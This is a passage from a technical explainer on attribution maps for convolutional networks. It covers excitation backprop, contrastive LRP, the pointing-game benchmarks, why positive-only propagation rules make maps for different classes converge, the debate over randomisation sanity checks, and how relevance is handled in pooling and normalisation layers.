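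The layer-by-layer recursion gives the same numbers as simulating walks or inverting a matrix, so neither is necessary. The Markov chain is useful mainly because it shows that the map is a linear function of the starting distribution. For example, starting with a probability of ½ on each of two classes gives the average of their two maps. The probabilities describe a walk that Zhang and colleagues defined, so a value of $2/3$ for $x_1$ is not a measure of the classifier's confidence.

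A walker can also get stuck at a neuron that has a positive bias and is active although none of its excitatory inputs is. The denominator in the formula is then zero, and Zhang and colleagues set all the outgoing probabilities to zero, so that neuron's probability disappears from the map. LRP loses relevance in a similar way when a bias absorbs it.

### Five steps for one layer

Zhang and colleagues give the calculation for a convolutional layer in five steps. The first sets the negative weights to zero. The other four match the four steps for LRP with $\rho(w) = w^+$ and no stabilising constant, using probabilities in place of relevance.

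In the lower layer of the small network, the probabilities from above are 1 for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_2$. The positive weights are 1 and 1 into $h_1$, and 2 and 0 into $h_2$, so running the layer forwards gives sums of 3 and 4. Dividing the probabilities by these sums gives $1/3$ and 0, and carrying these ratios backwards through the same weights gives $1/3$ for each input. Multiplying by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives $2/3$ and $1/3$.

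Dense and average-pooling layers use the same procedure. ReLUs pass the probability on unchanged, and max pooling gives it all to the largest input. Zhang and colleagues say excitation backprop takes about twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation, and they usually saved time by stopping before they reached the image.

### The same rule with a different starting value

The z-plus map of the small network was 2.67 and 1.33, which is 4 times $2/3$ and $1/3$. Both methods use the same fractions at every neuron and differ only in their starting value, which is 4 for the z-plus rule and 1 for excitation backprop. Since the recursion is linear, the two maps are always proportional if the activations are not negative. Arras, Osman and Samek state this equivalence in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) and treat excitation backprop as LRP with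 alpha 1 and beta 0 in every layer.

Their formula for LRP adds positive biases to the denominator, but Zhang and colleagues leave biases out. If $h_1$ had a bias of 1, the LRP formula would pass on $1/2$ and $1/4$ of its relevance and lose the remaining $1/4$ to the bias, while excitation backprop would still pass on $2/3$ and $1/3$. The two methods match exactly only if there are no positive biases or if both treat them the same way.

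Theoretical results about z-plus also apply to excitation backprop, because it uses the same rule. Recent theoretical papers tend to study the rule under its other names. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reviews LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and two gradient-based methods, and derives all four from one rule that filters out negative values. Excitation backprop is not one of the four, but Sixt and colleagues list it with deep Taylor decomposition among the methods that use z-plus.

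The starting value matters when the score is small or negative. If $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, the activations are 2 and 4 and the score is −4. LRP with z-plus would start from −4 and give all of it to $x_1$. Excitation backprop starts from 1 and gives $x_1$ a probability of 1, as it would for a high score. Its map therefore shows the relative support each input gives the class, but not whether the class's score is high or low.

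Excitation backprop also usually stops before it reaches the image. Zhang and colleagues subtracted an average from the pixels, which made some of them negative and violated the first assumption. They therefore read the map at an intermediate layer, which they chose for each network using a separate set of images. At each position, they added up the probabilities of all the channels, then enlarged the result to the size of the image. The probabilities still total 1 if no walker gets stuck, but summing over channels removes the information about which feature was selected at each position. A high value on a cat's head could come from a feature that detects fur or one that detects ears. Arras and colleagues ran the same rule down to the pixels, which was possible because their pixel values lay between 0 and 1.

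These choices suit a method for finding objects, where a coarse map that sums to 1 is good enough, but such a map doesn't account for the score.

### Subtracting the map for the opposite class

The MWP map for "elephant" in a picture of an elephant and a zebra may highlight both animals. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues construct a dual unit for each class, with the same input weights as the class unit but opposite signs. The elephant unit's dual represents "not an elephant". Subtracting the dual's map from the class map gives the contrastive MWP (c-MWP), in which neurons with equal probability in both maps cancel out.

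In the small network, the weights from $h_1$ and $h_2$ into the dual unit are −2 and 2. Only $h_2$ excites the dual unit, so $h_2$ gets a probability of 1. The weights into the lower layer are unchanged, and only $x_1$ excites $h_2$, so all of this probability goes to $x_1$.

| Map | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class (MWP) | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Dual | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Class minus dual | 1 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
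| Cut at zero (c-MWP) | | | 0 | 1/3 |

The MWP map assigns more relevance to $x_1$. The contrastive map assigns more to $x_2$, as do LRP-0, occlusion and Shapley values. Reversing the signs of the weights restored $h_2$, which z-plus had dropped because $h_2$ lowers the score.

The subtraction needs only one backward pass below the top layer. Let $P_0$ be the starting distribution, $P_1$ the matrix of winning probabilities for the top layer, $\bar{P}_1$ the matrix for the dual units, and $P_2, P_3, \dots$ the matrices for the layers below. The two maps share everything except the second factor, so

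$$C - \bar{C} = P_0\,(P_1 - \bar{P}_1)\,P_2\,P_3 \cdots$$

A program can therefore subtract at the first layer below the output and propagate the difference, which is 1 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$.

$P_1$ divides by the sum of the positive contributions and $\bar{P}_1$ by the sum of the negative ones, so their difference, the bracket in this formula, is the alpha-beta rule with alpha 1 and beta 1 in the later notation. LRP excludes this case by requiring $\alpha - \beta = 1$, because with equal values the positive and negative relevance cancel. A contrastive map therefore adds up to zero before its negative values are cut. It must have some positive values unless the two maps are identical, but it no longer divides a total among the inputs, so the $1/3$ for $x_2$ is neither a share of the score nor a probability of being selected.

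The one exception to this guarantee is when no neuron lowers the class score. The dual unit then receives no excitatory input, so its map is zero and the contrastive map equals the MWP map.

Contrast also gives no useful map for rules that already keep both signs. Under LRP-0, reversing the sign of the weights reverses the sign of every contribution and of their sum, so each contribution's share of the sum stays the same. If the class and its dual start from the same value, their maps are identical and the difference is zero everywhere. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they applied contrast to the magnitude of the gradient.

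### Contrastive LRP

Two years later, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, brought the idea to LRP. They run LRP once for the class and once for an opposite concept, starting from the same score $S$ both times, and keep the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

One version of the opposite concept is a dual unit, which has the same weights as the class unit but with their signs reversed. With z-plus in both layers of the small network, the class map is 2.67 and 1.33, and the dual map is 4 and 0, so the contrastive map is 0 and 1.33. This is 4 times the c-MWP map. The dual unit's output would be −4, but Gu and colleagues start the dual map from +4 so that the two maps have equal totals and can be subtracted without rescaling. For the larger networks in their experiments,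 they used z-plus above the first layer and the box rule for the pixels.

The other version contrasts the target with all the remaining classes and splits the score $S$ equally among them. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to the equal split. A picture of a spider on its web contains strong evidence for "spider" and none for "submarine", yet both classes get the same penalty when the target is "web". Many small penalties for absent classes can also cancel relevance that belongs to the target. The three authors instead start from the derivatives of the target's softmax probability $\hat{y}_t$ with respect to each logit, which are $\hat{y}_t(1 - \hat{y}_t)$ for the target and $-\hat{y}_t\hat{y}_n$ for every other class $n$.

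Suppose that three classes have logits of 4, 3.57 and −0.09, which correspond to probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. If the first class is the target, the starting values are:

| Method | Target | Close rival | Absent class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Softmax gradient | 0.24 | −0.234 | −0.006 |

The softmax version puts nearly all of the penalty on the rival class. In Iwana and colleagues' examples, the spider almost disappears from the map for the web. They also show failures in which the target filled the whole picture or was only a minor part of it, and the evidence for other classes overwhelmed the evidence for the target. If $\hat{y}_t$ is 1 to within rounding error, every starting value is zero.

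Contrast also works for hidden neurons, at least in the version with reversed weights. Gu and colleagues chose eight neurons from the first dense layer of VGG-16 while it classified a picture of a toyshop. The ordinary LRP maps were nearly identical. The contrastive maps highlighted different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla, a panda and the eye of an elephant, and covering the patch highlighted for one neuron often lowered that neuron's activation more than the others'. Gu and colleagues concede that the maps for similar classes remain similar. Contrast changes only the relevance that enters at the top, and many layers of z-plus can still blur the difference on the way down.

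### The pointing game

To compare maps, Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game. They give the method a picture and the name of an object in it, and take the highest point of the resulting map. A point on the object, or within 15 pixels of it, is a hit. The accuracy is the share of hits for each category, averaged over the categories. The classifier doesn't have to recognise the object, because the correct label is given, and the map doesn't have to cover the whole object.

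They used two collections of photographs, 4,952 from PASCAL VOC 2007 and about 40,000 from COCO, which has 80 categories and more crowded scenes. In many photographs, one object fills most of the frame and is hard to miss. They therefore also scored a difficult subset in which the named category covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. These are the results for GoogleNet, an image classifier from 2014, in percent:

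| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| MWP | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| c-MWP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals at each ReLU. A class activation map adds up the last feature maps, weighted by the class's output weights. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on VOC, so the scores on the full set are less impressive than they look.

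MWP, the random walk without contrast, did about as well as the gradient, so the whole advantage of c-MWP came from the contrast. That advantage also depended on the network. On CNN-S, a shallower classifier, c-MWP scored 78.7% on VOC, the gradient 78.6%, and MWP 73.7%. Contrast helped deconvolution even more than it helped MWP, raising its score from 49.4% to 67.7% on the difficult VOC images with GoogleNet.

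Zhang and colleagues also tested c-MWP on the same difficult images without the denominators in the winning probabilities. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly worse than pointing at the centre. Without denominators, the class map and its dual can have very different totals, which would be 18 and 8 in the small network. Scaling these two maps to the same total before subtracting raised the accuracy only to 58.1%, still below plain MWP, so the division has to happen at every neuron.

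The table can't show that excitation backprop is better than LRP. With z-plus in every layer, LRP gives the same map as MWP apart from biases and scale, and would have pointed at the same pixel if read at the same layer. The 6.5-point gap between 72.8% and 79.3% must therefore come from the settings. Zhang and colleagues ran the LRP authors' software in a single configuration and don't say which rule it used. They read its map at the pixels and blurred it slightly, but read MWP's at the intermediate layer that had worked best on the separate images. The software ran only on CPUs and took 30 seconds per map for VGG-16, so they left LRP out for that network. Gu and colleagues later wrote a GPU version that took 0.18 seconds.

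Pointing at the centre did surprisingly well on ImageNet too, so Gu and colleagues also made the pointing game harder. They kept the brightest part of each map, up to a set share of its total, and counted a hit only if all of that part lay inside the object's box. Contrastive LRP beat their z-plus version of LRP at every setting on both networks they tested. This comparison is fairer than the one from 2016 because the rules were the same with and without contrast.

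Arras and colleagues object that the pointing game assumes a classifier bases its decision on the object, when it may rely on the background. They also question whether maps for different classes should differ much. A network trained to name one object per picture processes the image the same way for every class until its last layer, so similar maps may be correct. The second objection applies less to the 2016 experiments, because Zhang and colleagues had retrained the output layers to recognise several objects at once.

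### Tasks where contrast does harm

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how well each method could draw a box around the main object in each of about 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They kept the part of the map above a threshold tuned for each method and drew the tightest box around it. They counted an error if its overlap with the correct box was less than half the total area the two boxes covered. This time MWP did better than c-MWP. Its error rate of 38.7% was the lowest in the comparison, while c-MWP's was 57.0%, close to LRP's 57.8%. The contrastive map usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to find a point on the object but not its full extent.

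A third experiment used a classifier trained on 6 million stock photographs to predict about 18,000 tags. The task was to find the region that a phrase in a caption refers to. The top-ranked region was correct for 28.5% of phrases with MWP, 26.2% with c-MWP, and 24.3% with either LRP or the gradient. For small objects, c-MWP was again more accurate than MWP, at 21.2% against 15.0%.

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, extended the method to video. Their network passes each frame through an image classifier and feeds the results in order to a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames. Recurrent networks normally use the hyperbolic tangent, which can be negative, so Bargal and colleagues replaced it with a ReLU instead of shifting the activations. They reported similar performance, but the maps explain the modified network rather than one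 that uses the hyperbolic tangent.

The walk now starts at the last time step and moves back through time as well as down through the layers. Bargal and colleagues rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 over all frames before the walk enters the image classifier. A frame's total then shows how much it matters compared with the others. To find when an action takes place, they start from the frame with the highest total in the contrastive map and extend the clip in both directions until they reach a frame with a negative total.

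They also played the pointing game on about 3,000 videos with boxes around the people performing each action. Treating each frame as a separate picture gave an accuracy of 55.8%, and propagating relevance back through time raised it to 61.5%. With contrast, it was only 39.1%. The contrastive map marked the waves for surfing and the hoop for a basketball dunk. A standing or jumping person appears in many actions, so the waves and the hoop may well distinguish these two, but they count as misses in this test.

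## Why positive-only rules can lose the class

Zhang and colleagues introduced contrast because the MWP maps for two classes in the same picture can look nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues explain that this happens because the z-plus rule multiplies relevance only by non-negative fractions, which makes different incoming signals more alike at each layer. After enough layers, the map hardly depends on the class it started from.

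### How two signals become one

One step of z-plus is a matrix multiplication. Put the relevances of the upper layer into a vector $r$, and let column $j$ of a matrix $Z$ list the fractions that neuron $j$ passes to its inputs. The relevances of the lower layer are then $Zr$, and the map at the pixels is

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r$$

Here $Z_1$ is the matrix for the layer next to the pixels, and $r$ contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for the others. These matrices have no negative entries. Each column sums to one if its neuron has an excitatory input and no relevance is assigned to a bias.

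Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Class A starts with all its relevance on one neuron and class B with all of it on the other:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
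| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.002 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two maps by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so both maps approach the same values, $4/7$ and $3/7$, which depend on the layers but not on the class.

We can also see this with excitation backprop's random walk, starting one walker from each class. The two columns overlap by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which lets us sample the walkers' steps jointly so that they land on the same neuron with probability 0.7, without changing either walker's own probabilities. Once they meet, they can take every later step together. The probability that they still haven't met after five layers is $0.3^5 \approx 0.002$, and only those walks can make the two maps differ.

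In our small network, the z-plus columns for $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(1, 0)$, so the lower layer shrinks any difference between two signals to a third of its size. The LRP-0 columns are $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(4, -3)$. Each column also sums to one, but the negative entry allows the two columns to be much further apart, so the same difference more than triples.

### The theorem and its conditions

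Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices. The matrices must approach a limit, and no column of that limit may be zero or orthogonal to another column. The product then approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector $c$. Such a matrix has the form $C = c\,\gamma^T$, so for any vector $v$

$$C v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

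The bracket is a single number, so the result always points along $c$, and the relevance entering from above can change only its length and sign. Researchers rescale heatmaps before displaying them, which hides any change in length. In the limit, the upper layers could therefore only flip the sign of the displayed map, even though the last layer decides which class wins.

The columns of $Z_1$, drawn as arrows from the origin, have no negative coordinates and together span a cone. Each column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is a sum of these arrows with non-negative coefficients, so it lies inside the cone. Multiplying by $Z_3$ gives arrows inside this new, narrower cone, and the narrowing continues with each product until only a single ray remains. The proof tracks the cosine of the widest angle between the columns. This cosine can't decrease from one product to the next and can't exceed 1, so it converges.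 Sixt and colleagues then show that any limit below 1 contradicts the conditions.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if their neurons share no excitatory input, in which case the two walkers can't meet at that step. This happens for neurons at different image positions in a 1×1 convolution, which mixes only the channels at each position. Signals there converge separately at each position, but relevance cannot move between positions. The patches of a 3×3 convolution overlap, so signals also converge across positions, though more slowly than in a dense layer.

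The proof ends by also excluding matrices that have a column with only one nonzero entry, a condition missing from the statement of the theorem. This exclusion is necessary for matrices in general. If the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 2), repeated multiplication leaves one column pointing along (1, 0) while the other approaches the direction of (1, 1). The z-plus rule doesn't need the exclusion as long as each column adds up to one, because the argument about the two walkers then applies directly.

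The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so it doesn't establish how far the signals have converged when they reach VGG-16's pixels. To estimate this, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers. The non-negative chains converged exponentially, and after seven layers their columns agreed to within rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only a little. The simulation treated every convolution as 1×1, so it shows how quickly the channels mix but not how quickly relevance spreads across the image.

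### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They used 200 validation images per setting.

Their most direct experiment keeps the network fixed and changes only which logit is explained. They computed one map for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen logit, then compared the two with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures similarity in brightness, contrast and correlation patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that the theory predicts will converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one image, the z-plus maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by a total of less than 0.0004.

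In another experiment, Sixt and colleagues traced the loss from layer to layer. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down, and measured the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. A value of 1 means that the two signals differ only in length. Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99 at some layer. Even in the six-layer network, the median for z-plus was above 0.999999.

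In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each position. A value near 1 means that the mix of channels at that position no longer depends on the starting signal. The amount of relevance there still might, so two maps could still look different. The comparison of two logits is stronger evidence of whether the maps look the same because it uses the whole map.

The remaining experiment uses a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They had found that an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produces images very similar to some attribution maps. To test whether a map depends on what a network has learned, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. The gradient map changed, but the map from guided backpropagation, a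 variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, stayed much the same throughout. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still put positive relevance on most of the handwritten digit, although the labels no longer had any real connection to the digits.

Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test on VGG-16 with more methods and found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical in the early layers. After they fixed it, guided backpropagation still failed the test, as did z-plus and its relatives. The maps from these methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the z-plus map, as a rank-1 matrix would. To avoid counting a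 flip as a real change, the team also compared each map with its inverted version and kept the higher similarity.

| Method | Do different starting signals converge? |
|---|---|
| z-plus, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backprop | Yes, and fast |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance kept apart | Yes |

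The result for alpha 2 and beta 1 doesn't follow from the theorem, because that rule has negative fractions. Nam and Lee (2022) give a possible explanation in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*. For a picture of a dog and a cat, they passed relevance down once through the positive weights and once through the negative ones. The two results looked much alike, because both depended mainly on which neurons were highly active. Doubling one pattern and subtracting a similar one gives roughly the same pattern, so the negative part of the rule removes very little.

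Comparing two versions of DeepLIFT gives the best evidence that the treatment of signs causes the convergence. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too, on the same networks and images. However, the maps for alpha 5 and beta 4, which keep more negative relevance, were noisier.

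Maps for different classes can also look alike without convergence, because multiplying by the input leaves black pixels with a value of zero blank for every class. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows gradient times input maps for several logits of a digit classifier, and the handwritten 3 is clearly visible in all of them. The maps can still differ in which strokes count for the class and which count against it.

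### Composites and contrast

A common LRP composite uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the upper layers changes this composite's maps, but mostly in how bright each area is. The outlines within an area stay the same. With LRP-0, the dense layers determine which positions receive relevance, and the signals start to converge only where the alpha-beta rule begins. Such a map could correctly assign more relevance to the dog than to the cat, but it would be much less reliable for finding out whether the classifier used the dog's ears for one breed and its fur for another.

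The composite helped less on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. The network's last convolutions work on a 7×7 grid, and a few 3×3 convolutions are enough to connect all of it. Signals therefore still converged across the entire image.

Contrastive LRP subtracts two maps that have already converged, so the difference is small. In the two-neuron example, it is 0.002 and −0.002 after five layers. Rescaling it for display turns these values into 1 and −1, which hides how small they were. The difference still contains real information about the class. But if the layers are alike, some differences fade more slowly than others, and after many layers only the slowest-fading one is left, whichever classes we compare. Contrastive maps can then start to look alike too. Nam and Lee also report that contrastive methods spread positive or negative relevance into the background.

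Contrastive excitation backprop puts negative values into the top layer. Sixt and colleagues accept that this makes the map more sensitive to the class, but argue that the map would lose this sensitivity in a network with more dense layers. Their argument is compatible with the gains from contrast in the pointing game, because Zhang and colleagues read those maps at an intermediate layer, before the rest of the network could reduce the difference between classes.

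### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking or rejecting methods by how much their maps change when the model's weights are randomized. Several of them had also worked on the original LRP paper. They accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but argue that a map can score badly on this test for other reasons.

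One of these reasons is noise. SSIM contains a factor that depends on the covariance between the two maps and is close to zero when they are unrelated. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given means and no negative covariance, those with zero covariance get the lowest expected similarity. They prove the same for rank correlation and show that squared error has a corresponding flaw. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random pixels each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in this test. In the 2023 conference version, Binder and colleagues add that tuning a method on this score may lead to choosing noisier settings.

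The same maps can also pass or fail the randomization test depending on whether the comparison uses their signs. In the original experiments, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the gradient times input map after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

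Binder and colleagues also argue that random upper layers leave much of the network's behaviour in place. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a correct map should leave the patch blank both before and after. Highly active neurons also tend to stay influential. Consider a neuron whose weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its inputs include $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and each large activation is at least $K$ times any small one. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones exceed it is at most

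$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9%.

Skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer alters the output even less. In a ResNet-34, randomising a single late convolution left the logits of the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with their old values. The LRP map also hardly changed, as it should when the output is nearly the same.

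In the same reply, Binder and colleagues also used occlusion to compare the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). They took the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, replaced them one after another with a blurred copy, and recorded how much the class probability fell. It fell substantially more for regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants than for those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The gradient methods had done better under random weights.

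### Which findings the reply answers

The reply is a convincing argument against ranking methods by this test. If random weights change the maps of two methods, the one whose maps change more is not necessarily better, because it may just be noisier. Binder and colleagues would keep the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have any effect. Using z-plus in every layer nearly fails even this check, since the maps were still almost identical after some of the convolutions had random weights.

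In the random-logit experiment, both maps come from the same trained network with the same activations, so randomising weights can't explain why they match. Some similarity is legitimate, as Arras and colleagues argue, but the logits weight their shared features differently, and LRP-0 maps reflect this. Noise is a fair objection to the other group of methods, whose similarities of 0.4 to 0.8 may exaggerate how much their maps reveal about the class, but it can't explain a similarity close to 1.

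The reply doesn't affect the theorem either, since it concerns the matrices of the backward pass and holds for any weights that meet the theorem's conditions. The cosine experiment also changes only the relevance, not the weights.

The occlusion results don't settle whether maps depend on the class. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, and blurring it lowers the score of its class even if the map would have marked the same object for every class. Guided backpropagation did well in this comparison despite failing the weight test. A test of class sensitivity would need pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, and would check whether removing the regions marked for the cat lowers the cat's score more than the dog's. The LRP variants in the comparison also included a rule that sets beta separately for each neuron, so their success isn't necessarily a success for z-plus. Similarly,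 the pictures that illustrate what survives randomisation come from a composite that keeps negative relevance, using LRP-0 in the dense layers and the gamma rule in the convolutions.

### Revised randomisation tests

Weber and Lapuschkin, who had both worked on the reply, later helped to repair the test. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduce the noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly disturbed copies of the image. They also randomise the layers from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers can't keep passing their features to random upper ones. As Binder and colleagues had predicted, the gradient methods did worse with less noise, while z-plus barely changed. But averaging cut the largest gap between methods by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of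 noise seems to account for only a small part of the gap.

Their other proposal replaces the comparison between maps with the rise in entropy of a map's values once all the weights are random. Entropy here measures how evenly the values spread over a histogram. None of the ten attribution methods tested was best across the four combinations of network and dataset, and none reached the entropy of a purely random map. But a histogram doesn't record where the values are. Moving all the relevance from the cat to an equally large dog would leave the entropy unchanged, so this score can't show whether a map depends on the class.

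Researchers still randomise layers in both directions. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) starts at the lowest layer of a ResNet-18, while *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) starts at the top, as the original test did. Both papers use the test to check that their new method responds to the weights, which is close to the yes-or-no use that Binder and colleagues recommend.

Randomising from the bottom layer up avoids the problem of preserved features, but it also hides the weakness that Sixt and colleagues found. The direction $c$ of a converged map comes mainly from the lower layers, so randomising them changes the z-plus map right away. The rule can therefore pass the test and still produce the same map for the cat and the dog.

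## Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

A propagation rule such as z-plus covers layers that compute weighted sums. Image classifiers also contain layers that shrink the image, rescale activations or add the output of one layer to that of an earlier one. Users must also choose how relevance passes through each of these layers, and this choice can matter as much as the propagation rule. With batch normalisation, the choice can move all the relevance from one input to another even though the network computes the same function.

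### Pooling

A pooling layer replaces each small block of activations in a channel, often two by two, with a single number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so LRP-0 and z-plus divide the relevance in proportion to the activations.

In max pooling, LRP and excitation backprop usually give the largest activation all the relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, write this as a convolution whose filter depends on the input, with a weight of 1 for the largest activation (or for several, if they tie) and 0 for the rest. The alternative is to divide the relevance in proportion to the activations, as in average pooling. Suppose a block contains the activations 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the pooling unit has a relevance of 5:

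| Division | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2.83 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the two largest inputs to a max-pooling window are 5 and 4, setting the 5 to zero lowers the output by only 1, because the maximum is then 4. Winner-take-all ignores this and assigns all the relevance to the 5. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the inputs comes closer to the Shapley values in this example, but LRP-0 then no longer matches gradient times input.

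Winner-take-all gives sharper maps than proportional division. VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers that each halve the width and height, so one position after the last layer corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Proportional division spreads relevance over every active position in each pooling block, while winner-take-all sends each channel's relevance to one position, so only the convolutions can spread it.

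The drawback is that the map can jump. If the 4 rises to 5.01, the output changes by 0.01 but all the relevance moves to a neighbouring position. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that this can happen under every rule they study, whereas a ReLU switching on or off makes LRP-0 jump but not z-plus. When they disturbed VGG-16 with noise of standard deviation 0.00001, the LRP-0 map changed by 1.5% and the other maps by 0.06% to 0.11%. All the maps pass through the same pooling layers, so at this noise level, changes in which input is largest seem to matter less than ReLUs switching.

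### Local response normalisation

Some older image classifiers contain layers that divide each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations around it:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are positive constants, and the sum includes $x_k$ itself. A highly active neighbour lowers $y_k$ without adding a term to it, so there are no contributions $z_{ij}$ to use for sharing out the relevance. Zhang and colleagues ignore these layers in excitation backprop, so $x_k$ receives everything that $y_k$ received.

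*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* uses a Taylor expansion to give the neighbours a share. It compares the actual activations with a state in which only $x_k$ is active:

$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc \sum_{j \ne k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

The first term is the value $y_k$ would have without its neighbours, and it is assigned to $x_k$. Each negative term is assigned to the neighbour that suppressed $x_k$. The slopes are computed at the actual activations because every neighbour's slope is zero in the comparison state, so using those slopes would assign the neighbours nothing.

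With $b = c = 1$, an activation of 2 and one neighbour at 1, the output is 0.33. The approximation gives 0.29, slightly too low, by adding 0.40 for the neuron and −0.11 for its neighbour. Scaled to add up to one, their shares are 138% and −38%.

The paper compares the two treatments with a deletion test, which replaces pixels with random colours in the order the map ranks them and records the class score as they are replaced. A smaller area under the score curve means the map better identified the important pixels. On CIFAR-10, the expansion lowered the area from 37.1 to 35.5 with the epsilon rule at 0.01, and from 56.1 to 53.8 with the alpha-beta rule at 2 and 1. On ImageNet and a collection of scene photographs, it lowered the area by 25 to 36 points with an epsilon of 0.01 or 1, but raised it by 5 to 8 points with an epsilon of 100. With the alpha-beta rule, it changed the area by at most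 2 points. A large epsilon already smooths out small contributions, which may be why the extra detail no longer helped at 100.

### Batch normalisation

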